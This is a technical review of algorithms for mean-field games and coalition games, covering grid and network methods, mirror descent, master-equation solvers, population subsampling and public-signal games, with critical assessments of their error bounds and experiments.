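The grid method adapts Nash Q-learning, which Junling Hu and Michael Wellman introduced in 2003. Each planner i keeps a table Qⁱ(μ, h¹, …, hᵐ), where μ now lists the distributions of all m coalitions and hʲ is the rule that planner j gives its agents. Ordinary Q-learning would use the highest value at the next distribution, but no planner controls the other planners' rules. The algorithm instead treats the values at the next distribution as the payoffs of a one-shot game, called the stage game, and computes a Nash equilibrium of it. The update is

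Qⁱ(μ, h¹, …, hᵐ) ← (1 − α) Qⁱ(μ, h¹, …, hᵐ) + α [ rⁱ + γ Nashⁱ(μ′) ],

where μ′ is the next distribution after rounding and Nashⁱ(μ′) is planner i's payoff at the stage game's equilibrium.

Having several planners makes the table much larger. With two coalitions, three states and three actions, if all shares and probabilities are multiples of 50%, there are 36 pairs of distributions and 216 rules per planner, so each planner's table has about 1.7 million entries. With multiples of 20%, each table has about 4 × 10¹⁰ entries, and each update requires computing an equilibrium of a game in which each planner has 9,261 options.

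Shao and colleagues prove that after enough updates the table is within

ε + [ (L_r + γL_V L_Φ m)/(1 − γ) ] ε_A + [ γL_V/(1 − γ) + L_r + γL_V L_Φ ] ε_S

of the true equilibrium values. This is Carmona and Laurière's bound for a single planner with one extra factor, m, because every planner's rule is rounded. With γ = 0.9, L_r = L_Φ = 1 and L_V = 10, the grid error for two coalitions is at most 190ε_A + 100ε_S.

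The theorem assumes that each stage game has a joint choice that gives every planner its highest possible payoff. This all but rules out conflict between the coalitions. Shao and colleagues report that the algorithm seems to work without this condition, and their test game appears to violate it. In that game, two coalitions occupy a ring of three positions. Coalition 1 is penalised heavily for moving and lightly for overlapping with coalition 2, while coalition 2 is penalised for every difference between its distribution and coalition 1's. Coalition 1 therefore wants to avoid coalition 2, which wants to match it exactly, so no outcome is best for both.

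After about 4,000 training episodes, the average exploitability settled at around 471. For comparison, coalition 2 can lose at most about 1,414 in a single step. When each coalition instead ran ordinary Q-learning without observing the other, exploitability was 2,355.

### The same problem with networks

For larger games, Shao and colleagues use a variant of deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a method that Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues published in 2016. Each planner has two networks. The actor takes the distributions of all the coalitions and outputs a rule, as one probability per state and action. The critic estimates the Q-value of the planner's own rule at those distributions. Training repeats three steps:

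1. Every planner applies its actor's rule with some random noise added, and the program stores the distributions, rules and rewards.
2. The program draws a batch of stored steps and moves each critic's estimate closer to the reward plus the discounted estimate at the next distribution.
3. It adjusts each actor in the direction that raises its critic's estimate.

The actor saves even more than the critic does because it outputs a rule directly, as |S||A| numbers, so the planner doesn't have to search a grid of rules.

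The largest test has four connected rooms of 25 cells each and two coalitions, so the networks take 200 numbers as input. The actor has about 260,000 weights, based on the layer sizes that Shao and colleagues give. A grid over pairs of distributions would need at least 10¹³⁸ points for a rounding error of 0.1 per coalition, before counting any rules. Training took up to seven days on one graphics processor.

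In this game both coalitions want to spread out and avoid each other, and coalition 2 also incurs a penalty for passing through the doors. Another game has four coalitions on a 5 × 5 map, each chasing the next one in line. In the last game, two coalitions on a 5 × 5 map try to reach target distributions in opposite corners without colliding. The table gives the average exploitability in all four games.

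| Game | Method | Input size | Baseline | Shao and colleagues | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of three positions | grid | 2 × 3 | 2,355 | 471 | 80% |
| Four rooms | networks | 2 × 100 | 3.13 | 2.16 | 31% |
| Predators and prey | networks | 4 × 25 | 131 | 38.8 | 71% |
| Target distributions | networks | 2 × 25 | 2.69 | 1.39 | 48% |

The reductions are all above 30%, but the baselines are weak. For the network games, the baseline is the same method with the other coalitions' distributions hidden. The comparison therefore measures how much a planner gains from observing its rivals. No game was solved with both a network and a grid, so the results don't show how the two compare in accuracy.

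In the four rooms, a coalition can earn at most about 1 per step, or 40 in total, so an exploitability of 2.16 is fairly small. But in the predator game, a predator whose prey is spread evenly collects about 4 per step wherever it goes, or roughly 80 in total. The exploitability of 38.8 is almost half of that, so the policies in this game are still some way from an equilibrium.

The training steps don't force the planners toward an equilibrium. Each planner improves against whatever the others are currently doing, and in the two-route game that kind of adjustment cycles forever. Shao and colleagues leave convergence to future work. They know of no convergence proof for DDPG that would apply in their setting, and a proof for games would also have to show that the limit is an equilibrium.

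The paper proves that an exact equilibrium of the infinite game is nearly an equilibrium for finite coalitions, with an error of order |S|√|A|/√N for coalitions of N agents. The proof requires γ(1 + L_π + L_P) to be below 1, where L_π measures how strongly the policies react to the distribution. The predator game uses γ = 0.99, so L_π would have to be below about 0.01. But L_π is at least 1 if a predator turns around when the prey moves from one side of it to the other. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the reactive policies that the game calls for.

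### Learning master policies

Perrin and colleagues began this line of work for games among individual agents with their 2021 paper on master policies, which generate an equilibrium from any starting distribution. They combined fictitious play with deep reinforcement learning. In each round, a network learns a best response to the average of the past populations, from several starting distributions at once.

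Policies are hard to average when they are neural networks, because averaging the weights of two networks doesn't average their policies. The method therefore has to keep the old networks and run all of them to simulate the average population, which takes more memory and computation with every round.

Mirror descent has a similar problem, since it needs the running total of all past Q-functions. Zida Wu and colleagues avoid storing these in *Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games with Common Noise* by recovering the total from the latest policy. Suppose the totals for two actions are 3 and 1 and the temperature τ is 1. The softmax gives probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12, whose logarithms are −0.13 and −2.13. The logarithms differ by 2, just as the totals do, and a softmax depends only on differences. So it is enough to train one network to approximate

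Qᵏ(s, a, μ) + τ log πᵏ⁻¹(a|s, μ),

where Qᵏ is the Q-function of the current policy and πᵏ⁻¹ is that policy. Applying the softmax to this sum gives the same next policy as adding up every Q-function since the start. The equivalence is exact if the network is, but a trained network only approximates the sum, and Wu and colleagues have no convergence proof for the full algorithm.

The policies were trained on five starting distributions and tested on five others. In the two exploration games, agents on an 11 × 11 map, with or without internal walls, earn more in emptier cells. The beach game also rewards agents for being near a bar, and the linear-quadratic game rewards them for being near the population's average position. The table shows exploitability on the test distributions after 200 rounds. "Blind" policies depend only on time and the agent's own state. Blind mirror descent is Wu and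 colleagues' algorithm without the distribution as an input.

| Game | Blind fictitious play | Blind mirror descent | Master fictitious play | Master mirror descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration 1 | 135 | 163 | 85 | 78 |
| Exploration 2 | 146 | 160 | 73 | 60 |
| Beach bar | 83 | 62 | 40 | 22 |
| Linear-quadratic | 0 | 0 | 23 | 8 |

Observing the distribution clearly helps in the first three games. Mirror descent also beats fictitious play, though only by 8% in the first exploration game. In the linear-quadratic game, the extra input makes the results worse. The penalty for moving is so small there that agents that don't observe the distribution can all gather at a fixed spot, wherever they start, so the distribution is mostly irrelevant to the network's task.

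Even the best policies are far from an equilibrium on new distributions. In an evenly spread population on the open map, an agent earns about 4.8 per step, or 144 over 30 steps, so an exploitability of 60 or 78 is large. (The reward is −log μ(s), which has no upper limit as a cell empties, so a few nearly empty cells can inflate these figures.)

Wu and colleagues also handle common noise, by giving the network the history of shocks along with the distribution. They test this on two easy problems. In one, a bar on a beach with 11 positions may close halfway through the game. In the other, one of two preset sequences of shocks pushes the agents along a line. Both problems have so few possible histories that the tree of shocks described earlier would have been small enough to use directly.

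### Unfamiliar distributions

All the algorithms did worse on the test distributions than on the training ones. Wu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and too little training data. The simplex for 121 cells has 120 dimensions, and each round provides 150 distributions, which lie along five paths of 30 steps each.

Training on more starting distributions can require a larger network. When Wu and colleagues increased the number of starting distributions to 30, a network with two layers of 64 units no longer converged, so they switched to layers of 256 units. The input grows only linearly with |S|, but the size of the network and the amount of training depend on how varied the populations are, and nobody has established how fast they have to grow.

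Another test added new agents in the middle of a run. The crowd still spread out evenly by the end when 200 agents joined a population of 500, but not when 2,500 joined. The new agents had little time left to disperse, but Wu and colleagues also point to the training data, in which the population always started in one area and spread out from there. The data never included a dense new cluster in an already dispersed crowd.

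Sampling starting distributions at random doesn't solve this. Shao and colleagues generated theirs for the ring and predator games by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 for each cell and dividing by the total. On a 5 × 5 map, this almost never puts more than 10% of a coalition in one cell. On the ring, a coalition starts with more than 90% of its agents in one position about 0.6% of the time, yet every test on the ring puts whole coalitions in single positions. Drawing uniformly from the simplex has the same weakness when there are many states. With 100 states, the largest share in a random distribution averages about 5%, so concentrated crowds are rare.

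In practice, a network only needs to be accurate on the distributions that the population actually reaches, which may be a tiny part of the simplex. This is probably the main reason networks work as well as they do. It also means that a test result is weak evidence of accuracy for other kinds of starting distributions. The tests are also small; Shao and colleagues used between three and five sets of starting distributions per game.

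### Measuring exploitability with a learned best response

If the learning algorithm used to compute a best response finds only a suboptimal one, the measured exploitability is too low, and a poor policy can look close to an equilibrium.

In an ordinary mean-field game without common noise, backward induction avoids this problem by finding the exact best response from any starting distribution. On an 11 × 11 map with five actions and 30 steps, this requires computing about 18,000 Q-values. Wu and colleagues ran this check in experiments with 30 starting distributions, and mirror descent still did better than fictitious play in both training and testing.

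This shortcut does not work in coalition games, because when a whole coalition deviates, its distribution changes, and finding its best response means solving another lifted decision process. Shao and colleagues trained DDPG again to do this in the three network games. They tried many training settings to make sure that it gave reasonable responses, but their exploitability figures are still estimates, and probably too low.

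### Errors that feed back

A policy that reads the distribution can also amplify its own mistakes through a feedback loop that a blind policy doesn't have. If the network's action probabilities are slightly off, the population drifts. The network then responds to the changed distribution, which may cause more drift.

Lambrecht and Laurière quantify this effect for networks that imitate an equilibrium policy. Let δ be the average difference between the two policies' action probabilities, measured along the equilibrium path. If a single imitator joins a population that plays the equilibrium, it loses at most H²δ times the largest reward. If everyone imitates, the bound on exploitability contains the factor

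(1 + L_P + L_E)ᴴ,

where L_E measures how strongly the policies react to the distribution. Take H = 50, L_E = 0.2, transitions that don't depend on the population, and a largest reward and reward Lipschitz constant of 1. The single imitator then loses at most 2,500δ, while the bound on exploitability is about a million times δ.

The bound is much smaller if the imitator matches the population's joint distribution over states and actions at every step, instead of the equilibrium policy's choices at given distributions. With the same numbers, the multiplier is about 1,700. However, an imitator can meet this standard only if its errors don't build up.

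Lambrecht and Laurière faced a related problem when computing the equilibrium that the networks would imitate. In their two-state game the distribution is a single number, so they used a grid with 50 points. Their beach and night-club games have 20 states, for which a grid with a total error of 0.1 would need at least 2 × 10¹³ points. They switched to fictitious play with networks, which produced about 40 policies after 40 rounds. To get one usable policy, they trained a final network to reproduce the average population path of all these policies under many random sequences of shocks.

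This is a harder test of common noise than Wu and colleagues' two games, because the shocks can move people at different positions by different amounts. The fictitious-play runs approached an equilibrium in both games, but the bounds on exploitability don't cover them. Those bounds assume Lipschitz rewards, and the attraction of the bar or club vanishes abruptly once more than 10% of the population is there. The bound for a single imitator requires only bounded rewards.

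### Solving the master equation directly

A modeller who knows the rewards and transition probabilities can train such a network without reinforcement learning, by having it approximate the solution of the master equation, V(s, μ). Cohen, Laurière and Zell (2024) do this in *Deep Backward and Galerkin Methods for the Finite State Master Equation* for continuous-time games that end at a fixed time. They consider conventional grid methods practical for up to three states and too computationally demanding beyond that.

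One method works backward from the end of the game, where the value is known. It trains a separate network for each time step to be consistent with the network for the following step. The other trains a single network for all times. It substitutes the network into the master equation and measures the residual, the difference between the equation's two sides. The loss is the largest residual over a sample of times, states and distributions, including any mismatch at the end of the game.

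For both methods, Cohen and colleagues prove two results:

- Some network makes the loss as small as desired.
- Any network with a small loss is close to the true solution at every time, state and distribution. For the backward method, the time steps must also be short.

The second result is stronger than any available for the reinforcement-learning methods above because it bounds the error in terms of a quantity the program can monitor. Cohen and colleagues prove it by using the network to construct an approximate flow and approximate values for the agents, then comparing these with the true ones.

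The theorem concerns the largest residual over the whole simplex, but the program checks the residual only at a sample of distributions. The largest experiments have 15 states, for which a grid with a total error of 0.1 would need at least 5¹⁴, or about six billion, distributions. By the same volume argument, a program that samples the simplex uniformly needs about six billion draws or more, on average, to land within 0.1 of any particular distribution. If the residual is large only in a small region, the program will probably miss that region. The results also don't show how large the network must be or whether training will find the right weights.

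Cohen and colleagues compared their networks with conventional solutions for fixed starting distributions. This check can reveal an inaccurate network, but it can't rule out errors for starting distributions that weren't tested.

Cohen and Zell (2024), in *Asymptotic Nash Equilibria of Finite-State Ergodic Markovian Mean Field Games*, adapted the single-network method to games in which agents minimise their long-run average cost. They compared two strategies for a finite population: following the forecast of the infinite-population game, and using the master equation's solution to respond to the actual distribution. Both are approximate equilibria, with an error of order 1/√N for N players. In their numerical example, players who responded to the actual distribution had lower costs, and the population stayed closer to the equilibrium distribution.

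Their proof for the responsive strategy must handle another feedback loop. If one player deviates, the others observe a slightly different distribution and adjust, which changes the distribution again. Cohen and Zell show that these changes don't keep growing if costs satisfy a monotonicity condition, which roughly means that players prefer to avoid crowds.

### How much of the curse is gone?

Neural networks remove the memory problem. A few hundred thousand weights are enough to run a policy on 200 inputs, for which a table would be too large to store. But the resources needed to guarantee a given accuracy may still grow exponentially with |S|, and in the worst case they must. Claims that networks overcome the curse of dimensionality usually rest on the memory savings and on successful experiments.

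The experiments don't show how often the worst case matters, because the test games are simple. In all of Shao and colleagues' network experiments and in Wu and colleagues' games, the population affects rewards but not movement. Agents mostly walk between neighbouring cells of a map. The rewards depend on crowding in the agent's own cell, overlap with another coalition, distance to a fixed target, or an average position. The exploration games are also strictly monotone, which makes their equilibrium flow unique.

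In such games a good policy may need very little of its input. An agent exploring a map would probably do well by moving toward whichever neighbouring cell is emptiest, which takes five numbers instead of 121. The baselines in these experiments either omit the distribution or give a planner information about only its own coalition. None of them gives the agent a few well-chosen numbers, so we can't tell from the results whether the networks learned to use a high-dimensional distribution or found a simple rule that needs much less input.

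## Can a sample or a few statistics replace the distribution?

The networks in the previous section received every share of the population distribution, though they may have needed only a few. A designer can also reduce the input before learning starts, by giving the decision-maker a random sample of agents or a few statistics, such as an average or a price. Either option makes the table or network smaller but discards information that could have changed the decision.

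### Learning from k agents

In queueing theory, a dispatcher who sends each job to the shorter of two randomly chosen queues does much better than one who picks a single queue at random. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Global Decision Making* (Anand and Qu, 2024) generalises this idea to a "global agent", such as the operator of a power grid, whose decisions affect many passive local agents. *Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Anand, Karmarkar and Qu, 2024) then lets the local agents act as well.

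In their model, a local agent's next state depends on its own state and action and on the global agent's state s_g. The global agent's next state depends only on its own state and action. All N local agents and the global agent share one reward,

r = r_g(s_g, a_g) + (1/N) Σᵢ r_l(sᵢ, s_g, aᵢ),

so local agents never affect one another directly. The algorithm has a learning phase (the first two steps) and an execution phase:

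1. Pick k local agents and treat them as the whole population, with the reward averaged over k instead of N.
2. Fill in a Q-table for this small system. Each update simulates the next step m times and averages the best values that follow.
3. In the real population, the global agent draws a new random sample of k local agents at every step and takes the action that the table recommends for that sample.
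4. Each local agent draws k − 1 others, adds itself, and carries out its own part of the recommended joint action.

The error depends on k for the same reason that a poll of 1,000 voters is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. The share of sampled agents in any one state typically differs from the true share by an amount of order 1/√k, whatever N is. Replacing the population with the sample changes the average local reward by at most the largest local reward times the total absolute difference between the two distributions. That difference doesn't grow over time, because each local agent moves independently given s_g. The discounted sum of the errors over all steps is therefore at most 1/(1 − γ) times the one-step error, and acting on slightly wrong values at every step multiplies this bound by 1/(1 − γ) again.

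With high probability, according to Anand and colleagues' theorem, the loss compared with the best policy is at most

r̃/(1 − γ)² · √( (N − k + 1)/(2Nk) · ln(40 r̃ |S||A||A_g| k^(|A|+1/2)/(1 − γ)²) ) + 4/√k,

where r̃ is the largest possible reward and A_g is the global agent's set of actions. N appears only in a correction for sampling a large part of a small population. With 50 agents out of 100, for example, the correction reduces the first term by about 29%.

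The constants in the bound are large. For ten states, three actions of each kind, γ = 0.9 and r̃ = 1, a sample of 100 from 10,000 agents gives a bound of about 38, although the total reward can't exceed 10. Reducing the bound to 1 requires a sample of about 280,000 from a much larger population.

### How the number of states enters

In this formula |S| appears only inside a logarithm, under a square root. Going from 10 states to 1,000 would raise the bound in the example by only about 8%. But the proof contains an invalid step, which uses a bound on the largest error in any single share as a bound on the sum of the errors over all shares.

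Suppose a huge population is spread evenly over 1,000 combinations of state and action, and the sample has 100 agents. The published inequality puts the total absolute difference below 0.23 with 95% probability. But the sample can cover at most 100 of the combinations, so the difference is at least 1.8, out of a maximum of 2. For a population spread evenly over |S| combinations and a large sample of k agents, the typical difference is about 0.8√(|S|/k). The error still falls as 1/√k, but in a proof that relies on this difference, the constant grows with the square root of the number of combinations rather than the square root of its logarithm. A sharper proof might recover something close to the original claim, because rewards in this model are averages over agents, and the sampling error of a single average doesn't depend on the number of states.

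Samples also miss small groups. If 0.1% of a population is infected, a sample of 100 people has about a 90% chance of containing no infected person, which makes it look the same as a sample from an uninfected population. If infections double at each step, more than 10% of the population is infected seven steps later. Many mean-field models allow this kind of spread, though Anand and colleagues' model excludes it because its local agents can't infect one another.

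### Tuples, histograms and log N

The learner can describe its sample of k agents as a tuple, which lists each agent's state in order, or as a histogram, which counts the agents in each state. With |S| possible states, there are |S|ᵏ tuples. Anand and colleagues estimate the number of histograms as k to the power |S|, and their algorithm uses whichever description has fewer possible values by that estimate. This is usually the tuple when k is smaller than |S|. The exact number of histograms, C(k + |S| − 1, |S| − 1), is often far lower than the estimate.

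| States \|S\| | Sample k | Tuples | Estimate k^\|S\| | Exact number of histograms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | about 5 × 10⁴⁷ | 1 million | 5,151 |
| 10 | 5 | 100,000 | about 10 million | 2,002 |
| 10 | 20 | 10²⁰ | about 10¹³ | about 10 million |
| 100 | 5 | 10¹⁰ | about 8 × 10⁶⁹ | about 92 million |

Every tuple has exactly one histogram, so the histogram table is never larger, and the only advantage of tuples is that they are simpler to program. (When local agents choose actions, the table counts state-action pairs, so |S||A| takes the place of |S|.)

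If k is proportional to log N, the number of histograms is polylogarithmic in N, meaning at most a polynomial in log N. For example, with two states and two actions, a million agents have about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ possible histograms over the four state-action pairs. The natural logarithm of a million is about 14, and 14 agents have only 680 possible histograms. Anand and colleagues call this reduction an exponential speedup over mean-field methods.

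The comparison is with a method that stores every histogram of all N agents, but the grids described earlier, including Gu and colleagues' kernel method, already require an amount of computation that doesn't depend on N. With the sample size k proportional to log N, the error also shrinks very slowly. Halving it takes a sample four times as large, which means raising N to the fourth power, for example from a million to 10²⁴.

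Sampling avoids the exponential growth in |S| if k can stay fixed as states are added, because the number of histograms then grows only polynomially in |S|. But if decisions require knowing the whole distribution to within a total difference of 0.1, an evenly spread population requires about 64 sampled agents per state. Each additional state then multiplies the number of histograms by about 175. This is a larger factor than for the regular grid, because a random sample is less accurate than deliberate rounding.

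Anand and colleagues' experiments had at most 50 local agents. Reward rose steadily with k, and so did computing time. One of the two test problems, a model of traffic congestion, sets the global agent's state to the rounded average of the local states. The theorem requires the global state to evolve independently of the local agents, so it doesn't cover this problem.

### Taking turns to improve

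The 2024 algorithm requires every local agent to observe k − 1 others. *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling* (Anand and Karmarkar, 2026) drops that requirement. The global agent observes k sampled local agents, and each local agent observes only its own state and the global agent's state. With this information, the agents generally can't carry out the best joint plan, so the goal is an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which changing only the global agent's policy, or only the policy that all local agents share, can't raise the common reward by much.

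The algorithm alternates between the two policies. While the local policy is fixed, the global agent learns a best response by sampled Q-learning, and its table no longer has to include the local agents' actions. With ten states, three local actions and k = 20, the table covers about 10 million histograms instead of about 3 × 10¹³.

The local agents then learn while the global policy is fixed. This is harder because the global agent reacts to k sampled states, so a local agent can't predict what comes next from its own state and s_g alone. Anand and Karmarkar therefore simulate k local agents together. The simulated agents move one after another under a single shared rule, and the global state changes only after they have all moved.

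The program keeps a new policy if its estimated value exceeds the old policy's by more than a set margin, and stops when the two values differ by no more than that margin. Since all agents have the same reward, every accepted change raises the same total. That total has an upper limit, so the process must end. Agents with separate rewards generally have no such total. If one coalition wants to match another that wants to avoid it, the two can keep changing their policies in turn forever.

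Anand and Karmarkar prove that the result is within 2η of an equilibrium, where

η = 2r̃/(1 − γ)² · ( √(ln(2|S||A_g|√k)/(2k)) + 5/√k ).

The dependence on |S| is again logarithmic, and the analysis builds on the 2024 paper, so the same doubt applies. An equilibrium can also be much worse than the best joint plan. If a dispatcher gives priority to one warehouse zone and all the robots gather there, neither side gains by switching alone, even if everyone would do better in another zone.

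The main experiment uses a warehouse of this kind, with 1,000 robots in five zones. At each step the dispatcher picks a zone to prioritise, and each robot stays or tries to move to a neighbouring zone. A robot earns 10 for being in the priority zone and at most 1 for being elsewhere, with small adjustments for its action. Anand and Karmarkar trained policies for sample sizes k from 1 to 50, with 15 runs for each size. Rewards generally rose with k and then levelled off. In the run they illustrate, the dispatcher chose the most crowded zone more than twice as often with k = 35 as with k = 1.

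The theorem gives no useful guarantee for this warehouse. With γ = 0.95, the total reward is at most 290, while the margin 2η is about 26,000 at k = 35, so the algorithm would stop at its first comparison. Anand and Karmarkar explain that they designed the simulations to test the trade-off between reward and running time, not the constants.

In a second experiment, 500 robots on a line start in two clusters, with 55% in one and 45% in the other. A single sampled robot comes from the larger cluster 55% of the time, while the majority of a sample of 75 comes from it about 81% of the time. Positions are continuous here, so neural networks replace the tables. Rewards again rose with k, but the gains shrank. However, the dispatcher's network was helped by training data that included the true location of the largest group.

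Both papers assume a shared reward and nearly identical agents, so their results don't apply to commuters or rival traders. Both also assume that the dispatcher can sample uniformly. A dispatcher who can reach only nearby robots would get a biased sample, and making it larger wouldn't remove the bias.

### When an average is enough

A sample approximates the whole distribution, while a statistic keeps one feature of it exactly and drops the rest. A statistic is enough for planning only if it determines both the reward and its own next value, as the earlier example of the street with three blocks showed.

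Models with linear dynamics and quadratic costs meet this condition. Suppose an agent at position x chooses a move a, and its next position is x + a plus its own random noise and a common shock. Its cost at each step is a² for moving plus (x − x̄)² for its distance from the population's average position x̄. At the last step, the cost is a quadratic function of x and x̄. One step earlier, the agent minimises a quadratic function of its move, so its best move is linear in x and x̄. Substituting that move gives another quadratic function of x and x̄, so the same argument applies to every earlier step.

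If all agents follow a linear rule, such as

a = −K(x − x̄) − Lx̄,

averaging over the population gives a next average of (1 − L)x̄ plus the common shock. The rest of the distribution has dropped out. An agent can therefore act optimally and forecast the population from its own position, the average and the date. A planner who also wants to know the population's total cost needs the variance v, which follows an equally simple rule: its next value is (1 − K)²v plus the variance of the individual noise. On a line with 100 positions, one or two numbers replace 99.

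Hu and Laurière's banking model, described earlier, belongs to this family. Carmona and Laurière use a linear-quadratic model as a benchmark for learning algorithms because its solution is explicit.

The argument fails when the dynamics have a kink. Suppose everyone has to pay 1, but nobody's wealth can fall below 0. If everyone starts with 1, everyone ends with 0. If half start with 0 and half with 2, those with 0 can't pay and those with 2 end with 1. Average wealth is 1 in both populations before the payment, but afterwards it is 0 in the first and 1/2 in the second.

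### Households and average capital

A borrowing limit creates this kind of kink in Per Krusell and Anthony Smith's 1998 model, one of the best known in macroeconomics. Households differ in wealth and productivity. Each decides how much to consume and save, and none can borrow beyond a fixed limit. Firms use the households' capital and labour to produce output A·X^α·Y^(1−α), where X is average capital, Y is average labour, and A switches at random between a low and a high value. These switches are common noise, so the distribution of wealth keeps changing.

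Today's interest rate and wage depend only on A, X and Y:

interest rate = αA(Y/X)^(1−α) − δ, wage = (1 − α)A(X/Y)^α,

where δ is the rate at which capital wears out. With α = 0.5, δ = 0.05, X = 5 and Y = 0.933, the interest rate is 14.4% when A is 0.9 and 18.8% when A is 1.1. But a household deciding how much to save also needs to forecast future interest rates. Those depend on how much everyone else saves, and rich and poor households save differently. In principle, then, each household has to know the entire distribution of wealth.

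Krusell and Smith conjectured that average capital can almost replace the full wealth distribution. In their solution, households use a simple rule to predict the next value of average capital from its current value, and Krusell and Smith simulate the resulting economy to check that the rule fits. Average capital would be exactly enough if savings were a linear function of wealth, because moving wealth from one household to another would then leave total savings unchanged.

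Average capital cannot replace the distribution when savings are not linear in wealth. Suppose households save 10% of any wealth above 5. If everyone has 5, average capital stays at 5. If half have 0 and half have 10, the rich save 0.5 each and the average rises to 5.25. The two economies start with identical prices, but the interest rate at low productivity stays at 14.4% in the first and falls to 14.0% in the second.

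Achdou, Lasry and Lions (2022), in *Simulating Numerically the Krusell-Smith Model with Neural Networks*, tested the conjecture by having a neural network learn a second statistic. They described the wealth distribution with 27 numbers and trained four networks to solve the master equation, one for each combination of a productive or unproductive household and a fast or slow economy. Each network's estimate of a household's value can depend on the distribution only through the interest rate, which carries the same information as average capital when A and Y are known, and through one number summarising the 27, which the network learns to compute during training.

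During training, the program still updates all 27 numbers at each step and compresses them only when it evaluates a household's prospects. This avoids the problem of updating a statistic alone, since its current value may not determine its next one.

Achdou and colleagues found that savings depended mostly on the interest rate, as Krusell and Smith had conjectured, but that the second, learned variable seemed to add "a significant correction". They stress that the results are preliminary. The learned variable was also strongly correlated with the interest rate, so some of its contribution may be redundant. They show how savings vary with the two variables, but not how much accuracy the second one adds, which a modeller would need to know to decide whether one is enough.

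### Games with a public signal

In the previous examples the modeller chose the statistic, but in some games a statistic is all the agents can see of the population. *Recurrent Structural Policy Gradient for Partially Observable Mean Field Games* (Wibault, Forkel and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which everyone observes the same public signal, such as a price or a reported infection rate, but not the population distribution or the common noise. Many distributions can produce the same signal today, so the signal's history may help an agent tell them apart.

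Memory usually makes such a game much harder to compute, because the program has to track how many agents have each possible private history. With ten states and three actions, there are about 243 million of these histories after five steps. Wibault and colleagues avoid this by letting a policy depend only on the agent's current state and the history of the public signal. That history is the same for everyone, so the population is still a distribution over individual states.

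A recurrent neural network compresses the history. It keeps a list of 64 numbers and updates the list whenever a new signal arrives. The program does this once per step and uses the same list for agents in every state. Each round of training then has four steps:

1. Draw several random sequences of common noise.
2. For each sequence, compute the population's path exactly with the flow equation.
3. Work backward along the path to compute the expected reward from every individual state, averaging exactly over agents' own actions and random moves.
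4. Adjust the policy to raise the expected reward, while treating the population's path as fixed.

The method is called "structural" because it uses known transition probabilities in the second and third steps. It samples only the common noise, so its estimates vary less than those of ordinary reinforcement learning. Because the last step treats the path as fixed, the method solves games rather than the planner's problem.

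Wibault and colleagues tested the method on three games.

| Game | States | Actions | Steps | Public signal | Common noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-quadratic | 100 | 7 | 30 | average position | pushes everyone one way, later the other |
| Beach bar | 100 | 11 | 30 | average position, bar's location, whether it is open | the bar may close halfway through |
| Krusell–Smith economy | 1,000 | 20 | 128 | interest rate and wage | changes in productivity |

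The new method was compared with the same method without memory and with three reinforcement-learning methods that don't use the transition probabilities: a version of mirror descent and two versions of PPO, one with memory and one without. The new method reached the lowest or second-lowest exploitability in every game. Both structural methods, with and without memory, converged about ten times faster than the others in computing time. Part of this advantage comes from knowing the model, and that part wouldn't carry over to a population whose behaviour has to be learned from data. The software took 0.0003 seconds to update the population once in the linear-quadratic game, compared with 0.005 and 0.36 seconds for two existing libraries.

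Exploitability here measures how much an agent with perfect information, who sees the distribution and the noise, could gain by deviating. Even an exact equilibrium among agents who see only the signal could therefore have positive exploitability. Wibault and colleagues have no proof that the method converges to an equilibrium, although training was stable in all their experiments.

In the two smaller games, the methods without memory did poorly, and those with memory did clearly better. In the beach game, agents with memory moved away from the bar just before it might close. In the Krusell–Smith economy, the versions with and without memory had similar exploitability, because a household can infer most of what it needs to know from the two prices. But only households with memory spent more of their wealth as the end of the game approached.

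However, both of these behaviours depend on the date, which agents in these games can't see. An agent with memory can work out the date from its history of signals, so the results don't show how much its memory helps it infer the hidden distribution. A policy without memory that was also given the date would have been a useful comparison.

A public history also has limits. In the savings example, the two economies begin with the same prices, so a household that remembers every price cannot tell them apart until the prices diverge. By then it may have saved the wrong amount.

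An agent's private past can also contain information that the public history lacks. Wibault and colleagues give a counterexample in which half the population is in each of two states and a hidden coin flip decides whether everyone stays or switches. The distribution is 50–50 either way, and the public signal reveals nothing about the flip. An agent that remembers its previous state knows the result after one step. If agents then earn 1 for guessing the result correctly, those with private memory get 1, while those who know only their current state and the public history average 1/2. Letting policies use private memory would close this gap, but the program would again have to track an exponentially growing number of histories.

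## Can the agents learn an equilibrium by themselves?

In most of the methods so far, a program simulates the population, computes one policy and gives it to every agent. This is enough for an operator who controls a fleet of robots, or for an economist who only wants to know where a market will settle. But it doesn't show whether drivers or traders who each adapt from their own experience would reach the equilibrium.

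### What a central learner takes for granted

Benjamin (2025), in *Networked Communication for Decentralised Agents in Mean-Field Games and Control*, calls the usual arrangement central-agent learning. One representative agent gathers experience, a central computer updates that agent's policy, and every other agent immediately receives a copy. The computer must be able to communicate with every agent, though it doesn't have to observe them all. If it fails, the whole population stops learning.

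Central methods also usually need a simulator in which they can set the population distribution and restart the run. To find out how drivers fare when 70% of them use one motorway, a typical algorithm puts 70% of the simulated drivers there and reads off the travel times. A real road authority can't assign drivers to roads like this or restart the day. Yardim, Cayci and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Mirror Ascent for Efficient and Independent Learning in Mean Field Games*, compared five earlier methods for stationary games. All five require the algorithm to manipulate the population distribution, and only two can learn from a single run without restarts. Benjamin argues that such requirements partly explain why published applications, from electricity markets to robot swarms, have generally been modelling exercises.

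### One algorithm with two learning rates

A learner that can't observe the distribution may be able to infer it from its own history. If all agents follow the same policy and the population has settled down, the fraction of time one agent spends in each state should match the share of the population there. Angiuli, Fouque and Laurière (2021), in *Unified Reinforcement Q-Learning for Mean Field Game and Control Problems*, use this idea in two-timescale Q-learning. The learner keeps an ordinary table Q(s, a), which it updates by Q-learning with the reward r(s, a, μ), and an estimate μ of the distribution. After each move to a new state s′, it corrects the estimate:

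μ ← μ + ρ_μ [ δ(s′) − μ ].

Here δ(s′) is the distribution with everyone in s′, and ρ_μ is a learning rate, separate from the one for Q. If ρ_μ is 0.01 and μ puts 50% of the population in s′, the new estimate is 50.5%. With ten states and three actions, the learner stores 40 numbers and needs no grid over distributions.

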